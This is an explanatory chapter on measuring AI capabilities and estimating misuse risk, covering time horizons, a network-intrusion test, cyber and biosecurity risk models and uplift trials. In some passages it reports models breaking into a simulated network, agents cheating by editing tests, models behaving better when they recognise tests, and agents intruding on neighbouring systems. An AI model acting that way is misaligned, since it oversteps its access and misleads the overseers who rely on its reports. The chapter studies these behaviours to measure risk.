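On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed it.

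This one success is much stronger evidence than one correct answer on a multiple-choice test, because a random process would almost never produce a correct proof of that length. Claude couldn't have memorised the proof either, because nobody had found one before.

We can't tell from a single proof how often Claude would succeed on other problems of this difficulty, or how it would do without a mathematician. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So, strictly speaking, the proof shows what Alpöge and Claude can do together. Harding and Sharadin likewise distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it.

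#### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether models could break in without help. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs.

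Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% under the same conditions. Those conditions helped the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform against a network with an alert security team, or of what members of the public could do with them.

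It also shows how quickly a null result, meaning a failure to find an ability, can go out of date. If AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, when GPT-5.6 was one of OpenAI's leading models, and concluded that OpenAI's models couldn't break into a hardened network, that conclusion would have been wrong by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

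GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are still evidence about what that model could do with the tools and budget it had, but they provide little evidence about its successors. A report of a failed test should therefore give the model's name and the date, and readers should be wary of anyone who shortens it to "AI can't do this".

### Time horizons

Most test scores are hard to interpret because they depend on how difficult the questions are. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) tried to solve this by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured this way, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

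METR collects tasks and times skilled people on them. The original collection ranged from software tasks that take seconds to research problems that take hours. METR generally uses the average time of the people who succeed. For some tasks, mostly long ones, it has to estimate the time instead. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR records which ones they complete.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, and applies it to the logarithm of the human time. We can write it without logarithms as:

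P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)<sup>k</sup>)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. H is the 50% horizon, the task length at which t/H is 1 and the chance is one half. The steepness, k, controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

At the 80% horizon the model succeeds four times for every failure, so (t/H)<sup>k</sup> must be 1/4. This gives:

80% horizon = H / 4<sup>1/k</sup>

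Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its successes per failure fall from 4 to 1/4, a factor of 16, as task length rises by the same factor, so k is 1. For one-hour tasks, 1/H then equals 1/4, so the 50% horizon, H, is 4 hours. The 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 1 hour. With real data, a computer finds the values of H and k that best fit all the successes and failures.

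The next table compares this model with another that has the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve.

| Time the task takes a person | Chance of success, k = 1 | Chance of success, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |

An employer who needs dependable work on short tasks would prefer the steeper model, although both models have the same headline figure. GPT-6 Astra's horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% imply a k of only about 0.6, which gives a flatter curve than either column. Its failures are spread over tasks of very different lengths.

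A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the model may finish one in minutes. The figure applies only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly about software, so it doesn't show that the model can do everything a person does in 12 hours.

#### How uncertain the estimates are

*The Autonomous Frontier*, an online book chapter, gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the model's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In both cases the top of the interval is more than 11 times the bottom.

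Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives two main reasons. There are few very long tasks, and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. Models were also close to saturating the tests, so few failures remained to show where a model's limit lay.

Estimates of a model's 50% horizon are much less precise when they rest on few tasks. Suppose a model completes every short task and six of ten 12-hour tasks, so that all the useful information comes from the 12-hour tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on those tasks runs from about 26% to 88%. If k is 1, its 50% horizon could be anywhere from 4 to 86 hours. With 60 successes on 100 such tasks, the range would be about 12 to 28 hours.

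More long tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. At $300 an hour, that is almost $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks. METR enlarged its collection in January 2026 but acknowledged even then that the latest models could do nearly all of the tasks in it.

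Saturated tests may still be of some use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined transcripts, the records of how models worked on a task, and found that they contained information about capability that the scores no longer did. This is plausible, since two students may both get full marks when only one took a sensible route to the answer. The best method was to compare two models' transcripts side by side. In some fields, the models' reasoning and tool use were informative, but their messages were not.

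The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, recalculates the horizons to allow for this. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. Every horizon could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical skilled workers by as much as such people differ from one another.

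The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 doesn't affect how long horizons take to double. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with the length of the task. If METR had timed unusually fast people on the long tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and models would be improving faster than the trend suggests.

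#### The trend in November 2026

In January 2026 METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, which is nearly fourfold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, or grown tenfold a year. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

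The update also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Automatic checks work for tasks with a definite right answer, and developers can train their models with the same kind of check. Many parts of research have no such answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

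Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these weaknesses may not last. For now, they limit what we can infer from a 27-hour horizon, which is good evidence of how well a model handles long programming tasks with a clear goal, but much weaker evidence of how well it decides which goal is worth pursuing.

### Whether capability has a scale

We can conclude from the time horizons that AI capability is growing exponentially only if we have an interval scale for capability, like Celsius for temperature, and it is doubtful that we do.

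Suppose a company releases four models at equal intervals, with horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, so progress is accelerating if measured in hours but steady if measured in doublings. METR's results also look steady on a third scale, the plain share of tasks completed, which has risen by roughly 6 percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. All three scales put the models in the same order, but we can't tell from the results alone which scale spaces them correctly.

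Treating hours as units of capability leads to odd conclusions. In METR's updated figures, the time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The 426-minute gain from one version to the next would then be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which would amount to only 293 minutes.

One explanation is that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. A problem that takes a mathematician an hour may take a good student several weeks, but we would hesitate to say that the mathematician is a hundred times better at mathematics. If each doubling of human time is a roughly constant step in difficulty, then models' horizons would grow exponentially even if the models improved at a steady rate.

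Doublings may not be equal steps either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming equal steps. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's measure of difficulty also depends on assumptions about how ability relates to the chance of success, so it isn't a neutral scale, but it fitted the data better than assuming equal steps did.

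When many benchmarks are combined into one index, the measured gaps between models still depend on how scores are converted into capability. The research group Epoch AI publishes such an index, which uses an S-shaped curve for the conversion. On a standard curve of this kind, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

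Defenders of time horizons can point out that employers pay for work by the hour, so a system that can do eight-hour tasks might be worth twice as much as one that can do four-hour tasks. That would make the time horizon a real scale, but one that measures economic usefulness, and we would need evidence from workplaces that usefulness rises in proportion to the horizon.

#### Which claims about progress survive

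Claims about order are meaningful however the scale is spaced, since a newer model that completes more of the same tasks is better at them. Claims about the horizon itself are also meaningful, because eight hours is twice as long as four. New results could therefore refute the claim that "the 50% horizon on METR's tasks doubles every 3.6 months".

We can also measure how far one developer is behind another without knowing how much capability a score represents. If one company's models reached a certain score in January and a rival's reached it in July, the rival was six months behind at that level.

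Claims that progress has suddenly sped up are harder to judge. Smoothly changing the spacing of a scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sharp bend at a particular date, as a change in the tests can. The trend METR reports becomes steeper in 2024, around when models had finished most of METR's very short tasks and moved on to longer ones. If the longer tasks are better at separating strong models from slightly weaker ones, steady progress would look like acceleration.

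Epoch AI also found signs of acceleration on three measures. It cautions that all three mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where computers can check the answers. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger for those fields than for AI in general.

Claims such as "AI is twice as capable as last year" or "this release was a bigger leap than the last one" cannot be tested unless the speaker names the measure. A testable version would be about a particular job, such as how many flaws a model finds in a fixed set of programs.

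### Test scores and performance at work

Even on a perfect scale, a test score would not show how much a model helps people at work. METR examined this directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

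Developers in one study took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The best models of the time had time horizons of around an hour and could do a good deal of programming on their own.

The result is compatible with those horizons. METR's tests measured whether a model could complete a self-contained task, while the trial measured whether a tool saved time for people who already knew the code. Writing instructions, waiting for answers and correcting them can take longer than doing the work unaided. The trial was small and its tools are now old, but it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

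In February 2026, METR published newer estimates that pointed towards a speed-up from AI, perhaps of around 20%, but with serious caveats. The effect had become difficult to measure because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some avoided the trial or kept certain tasks out of it. If these were the tasks where AI helped most, the trial understated its benefit.

OpenAI has since measured how often AI agents complete tasks that its researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own staff, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the main figures.

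| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we treat the two groups as 3-hour and 6-hour tasks, the formula for time horizons gives a 50% horizon of about 0.9 hours in March and 2.4 hours in October, which is a doubling time of about five months. This is a rough calculation from two pairs of numbers, but it suggests rapid improvement at work as well as on tests.

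The level is much lower than on METR's tests, where the best public models reached 27 hours. Part of the gap may come from whose times are used. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outsiders it had hired on tasks from METR's own software. A task that takes an outsider 27 hours might therefore take an insider less than 3, close to the figure for OpenAI's researchers. Real research tasks are also less tidy than test tasks, and their goals may change halfway through.

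OpenAI's figures have weaknesses too, since the company estimated both the success rates and the human times. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the success rate on all their work would be lower. But they may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, in which case the rise from March to October understates the improvement.

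Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. A team that gave agents nine monitoring tasks for every such coding task would see a success rate of about 74%, and a team with the opposite mix would see about 30%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI agents in a day, far more than most employers would pay a person for the same tasks.

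## Risk: getting from a capability to an estimate of harm

A capability test measures only what a model can do, while an estimate of risk also has to cover how likely that capability is to lead to harm and how severe the harm would be. Before a model that can break into a company's network does any damage, somebody has to get access to it, want to commit a crime with it, get past the developer's safeguards and find a victim with weak enough defences. The victim might then lose a day's work or a hundred million dollars.

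### The chain from capability to harm

A gang might want to use a new model for ransomware, an attack that locks a company's files until the company pays. The table lists the steps between the model's capability and the loss, and the evidence someone could collect on each step.

| Link | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can the gang use the model? | Whether the developer sells access or has published the weights |
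| Intent | How many gangs would try? | Past attacks, arrests and developers' records of misuse |
| Safeguards | Will the model refuse, or a filter block the request? | Testers' attempts to get round the safeguards |
| Exposure | How many companies have defences that the attack would beat? | Surveys of unrepaired software, and trial attacks on replica networks |
| Damage | How much does a successful attack cost? | Losses that past victims have reported |

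Testers can run experiments on safeguards and exposure by acting as attackers. They can't test intent this way because real criminals don't take part in the experiments, so estimates of intent rely on what criminals did with older tools. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the safeguards off and no defenders, covered the model's capability and part of the exposure link, but not the other links.

Even a good experiment on one link between capability and harm can be a poor guide to real attacks. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. A gang that can send 500 independent requests has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer bans the gang after ten requests and it can't open another account, the chance falls to about 10%, even though the filter's test score is the same.

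The links also depend on who the attacker is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separate estimates for different kinds of actor. People working alone mainly gain information from AI and still lack practical skill, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment. Insiders may be able to get round identity checks and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective. States gain relatively less because they are already capable, but a small improvement to a large weapons programme could matter more than a big improvement to one person's plans.

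### How often a model misbehaves

An AI agent can cause harm without a criminal directing it, for example by breaking into a neighbouring system to finish an ordinary task. The risk depends on the agent's propensity to do such things, which testers estimate by running the model many times and counting the incidents. The propensity is harder to estimate when they count none.

If the true rate of misbehaviour is p per task, the chance of seeing no incidents in n independent tasks is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance only 5%:

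(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Suppose a model completes 10,000 test tasks without misbehaving. The upper bound on its rate of misbehavior is then 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If a billion people each give the model one task a day, that rate would mean 300,000 incidents a day. The true number might be zero, but we can't determine that from this test. Lowering the bound to one incident a day would take three billion test tasks without misbehavior, which would cost $300 million at 10 cents each.

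The rule also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of real ones. If a model misbehaves only when a user has left a password in a file, and no test task includes such a file, running more of the same tests won't reveal the problem. The same is true if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

#### Cheating rates

Non-zero propensities are easier to measure. Suppose testers run two AI agents through the same 25 scenarios, 40 times per scenario, and count the runs in which each agent cheats, for example by editing the tests its code has to pass. Agent A cheats in 8 of its 1,000 runs, or 0.8%, and agent B in 40, or 4%. A buyer choosing an agent for unsupervised work would have good reason to care about the difference.

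The percentages are harder to apply to everyday use. A rate of 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the rest. In the second case, a user whose work never resembles that scenario would see no cheating. The harm from cheating also varies. An agent that fakes a test result in a hobby project wastes an evening, but faking one in hospital software could injure someone. To estimate risk from a cheating rate, we would need to know how many tasks of each kind people give to agents and how often someone catches the cheating in time.

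### Multiplying the links together

For misuse, a simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that without AI, 100 gangs attack small companies, each gang makes 4 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 400 attempts, 20 successes and $40 million of damage a year. Now suppose that AI draws in 50 more gangs, raises each gang's attempts to 6 a year, and raises the success rate to 8%. That makes 900 attempts, 72 successes and $144 million of damage a year.

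Together, these three modest changes make the damage 3.6 times as large (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.6). Measuring only the success rate would have shown a factor of 1.6.

An attack has several steps and the gang has to complete all of them, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each step. Five steps with a 55% chance each give about 5%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. A small trial could easily miss an improvement of five percentage points per step, but it raises the number of successful attacks by more than half.

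Errors multiply in the same way. The next table starts from the $144 million estimate and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Damage | High value | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers (150) | 100 | $96 million | 300 | $288 million |
| Attempts each (6) | 4 | $96 million | 10 | $240 million |
| Chance of success (8%) | 4% | $72 million | 12% | $216 million |
| Damage per success ($2 million) | $1 million | $72 million | $6 million | $432 million |
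| All four together | | $16 million | | $2.16 billion |

Each low or high value is a reasonable guess by itself, yet the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 135. These extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because the four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the estimate should still be a wide range.

### A six-step method

Other industries also estimate disasters too rare to observe in tests. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take three billion hours of flying, so engineers estimate how often parts fail and combine the results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose something similar for AI. Most of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how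 to manage AI risks. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. The categories they use for cyber attacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is plausible and representative.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate a baseline for each number in a world where AI gives attackers little or no help, using past incidents and expert review.
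4. Choose indicators of AI capability, which in practice means benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range of annual damage.

The fifth step is to build a table that links test scores to risk. An expert might say that a gang's chance of success is 6% with an AI that can solve only easy tasks, 8% with one that can solve medium tasks and 15% with one that can solve the hardest. When a company releases a new model, testers run the benchmark and look up the matching values without reconvening the experts. This works only if the benchmark measures something that matters to attackers, so any weakness in its validity also weakens the risk estimate.

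The last step uses Monte Carlo simulation. Each expert gives a best guess and a range for every number. A computer picks a random value for each number, choosing more likely values more often, then multiplies the values together and records the resulting damage. After thousands of repetitions, the results show the average damage and how often damage exceeds, say, $1 billion. Murray and colleagues draw all the numbers in a repetition from the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about both attackers and damage, those estimates are used together.

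#### Nine models of cyber attacks

Much of the same team applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between. The indicators were Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

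The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. The nine worked on one scenario, ransomware against small companies. It had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had up to 50 estimates to make. The experts then discussed their estimates with each other and revised them. For the remaining scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different security experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

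In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. An AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks raised it further. No single factor explained the increases. The researchers calculated each factor's share by comparing the logarithms of the factors' increases. In the invented ransomware example, this method would attribute about 32% of the increase to the extra gangs, 32% to the extra attempts and 37% to the higher success rate. Across the nine scenarios, the factor with the largest share varied, but it was never the number of attempts.

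Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But part of the fall seems to come from the way the simulated experts gave their ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method uses the average

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

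where a is the lowest possible value, b the highest and m the most likely. If the baseline is most likely 100 gangs but could be anything from 50 to 600, the average is 175. Suppose a simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely number to 110, with a narrow range of 80 to 140. The average is now 110, so the model shows a fall of 37% even though the expert predicted a rise. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

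The human and simulated experts could be compared on ransomware against small companies. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The humans were not always consistent. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

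The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, which seems right. Their estimates for "current" AI are also out of date, because they refer to systems that could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardened network in every run, is almost certainly well beyond that level.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which events affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each event. Murray and colleagues use one to combine the steps of an attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares Murray and colleagues' method with a broader kind of network that Krystal Jackson and others proposed earlier that year.

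Jackson's network starts from a threshold at which a government or company should act, for example by pausing a release, and estimates the chance that AI-enabled cyber attacks have crossed it. The network leaves out many details of individual attacks but includes defenders and safeguards. The nine scenarios mostly hold defenders and safeguards fixed. Murray and colleagues assume, for instance, that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities.

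New evidence can change the probabilities in such a network. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that AI gives criminals substantial help, and that a surge in attacks by beginners is 60% likely if it does and 20% likely if it doesn't. The probability of a surge is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 with substantial help and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 without it. If we see a surge, the chance that AI is helping substantially rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or 56%.

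The tables grow quickly, however. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, more than any expert would fill in carefully. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network has to leave out feedback, such as when attacks lead companies to improve their defences and better defences lead attackers to change their methods.

A company that wants to know which step of an attack to defend would learn more from the scenario method, while a regulator that wants to know whether risk has exceeded a threshold might prefer Jackson's network. Using both can also help a security team set priorities. Even if the two methods give different estimates of the total damage, both may show that repairing software faster would prevent more of it than training staff.

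### Biological risk and the size of uplift

Cyber attacks happen every day, so researchers estimate their baseline partly from data. Nobody has comparable data on large epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident. For these, researchers have asked experts about the risk and run trials to measure how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory.

#### The epidemic-risk survey

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest survey of its kind when it came out. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems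 with laboratory experiments. With at least 100,000 deaths in such an epidemic, that rise of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

Most participants thought AI would not reach this level on the virology test until after 2030, but it already had. In April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top-performing virologists. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

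The test result is a reason to keep the estimate of risk above 0.3%, but it is not enough to conclude that the risk is now 1.5%. The experts had said in advance that this result would worry them. However, some of them may have assumed that an AI able to pass the test could also guide a beginner through the practical work. If AI can pass without that ability, the result is less alarming than they expected.

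The survey also covered a more direct condition, that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert's estimate in that case was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had strong protections against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, safeguards would remove almost all of the added risk, so an estimate based on capability alone could be about three times too high.

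#### Trials with beginners

A test score can't show how much a novice gains from using a model. METR notes that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether the model would help a novice with laboratory work. Researchers can find out by running a randomised trial in which some novices get AI and others don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question at the time. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that represent the steps of building a virus. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core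 tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through each procedure. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

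The main result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than "no difference" suggests. There were only nine successes, so the 95% interval for AI's effect on completing all the core tasks runs from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. But the result is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months.

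Results are very different when the work is done entirely on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 paper on measuring uplift for weapons, compares the studies so far. In one, 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks when they used AI. This appears to be *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which concludes that AI can bring people with limited training up to expert level or beyond on such tasks. This finding is compatible with the laboratory trial's result, because the trial also required manual skill and weeks of persistence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies, and recommends measuring planning, practical work and recovery from mistakes separately.

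#### From uplift to risk

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they came out. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, were closest, at 16%.

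Participants also estimated the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, defined as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the other group did. Their median estimate of outbreak risk in that case was 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to go with roughly double the original risk. That is plausible, since beginners are only one source of the danger and they lack more than laboratory skill.

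The trial's models were already old when the results appeared. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues for running such trials about every six months, and adds that we don't yet know whether they overstate or understate AI's effect outside the laboratory. A determined group might have years to work and some training, which the trial's novices lacked. But it would also have to avoid attention and find materials, which the novices' fully stocked laboratory provided.

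### Why risk models are hard to validate

The usual way to check a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. Jackson and colleagues describe several obstacles to doing this for AI risks.

Records of incidents are incomplete. Criminals don't publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, so researchers know neither the number of attempts nor the share that succeed. Public lists of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped to find or exploit them. There are no cases of the worst outcomes. By the rule of three, rejecting an estimated 1.5% annual chance of a major human-caused epidemic would take 200 years without one.

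Rare, very large losses also make existing records unreliable. In the ransomware example, 72 successful attacks a year cost $2 million each. If one in every thousand successful attacks instead spread across the economy and cost $5 billion, the average cost per attack would be $7 million and the expected annual damage would be $504 million. But 93% of years would have no such attack, and their losses would look just like those in the $144 million model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when a few events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

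A second difficulty is that researchers are losing the AI-free baseline they need to measure uplift. Most of the baseline figures in the nine cyber models come from before criminals used AI widely. If ransomware losses double by 2028, researchers won't be able to tell from the records whether AI caused the whole increase, whether losses were rising anyway, or whether they would have tripled if defenders hadn't been using AI too. Researchers can still create an AI-free group in a trial, but METR's programmers increasingly refused to work without AI, and future laboratory trials may have the same problem.

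Finally, the inputs are correlated. A model that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it, and a more reliable attack attracts more attackers. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. In one, AI helps little, and 100 gangs succeed in 4% of their attempts. In the other, it helps a lot, and 300 gangs succeed in 12%. With 6 attempts per gang and $2 million in damage per success, the total is $48 million or $432 million, an average of $240 million. Averaging the inputs separately would give 200 gangs, an 8% success rate and only $192 million.

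Correlation also widens the range of possible results. Suppose each of the four inputs in the $144 million estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total will probably fall between about $36 million and $576 million. If they are all in the same direction, the range is $9 million to $2.3 billion. Estimating the correlations would help, but five inputs have 10 pairwise correlations and ten inputs have 45, and there is little data on any of them.

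#### Partial checks

Some predictions can still be checked against records. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If consistent records then show no increase from year to year, something in the model is probably wrong. This check works best for common attacks, where a single year contains many cases.

Researchers can also check one part of a model at a time. For example, the laboratory trial tests any model's assumption that AI would make most novices competent. Researchers can also change an input and see how much the result changes. If doubling the number of attempts hardly affects which defence looks best, they don't need to spend months estimating that number.

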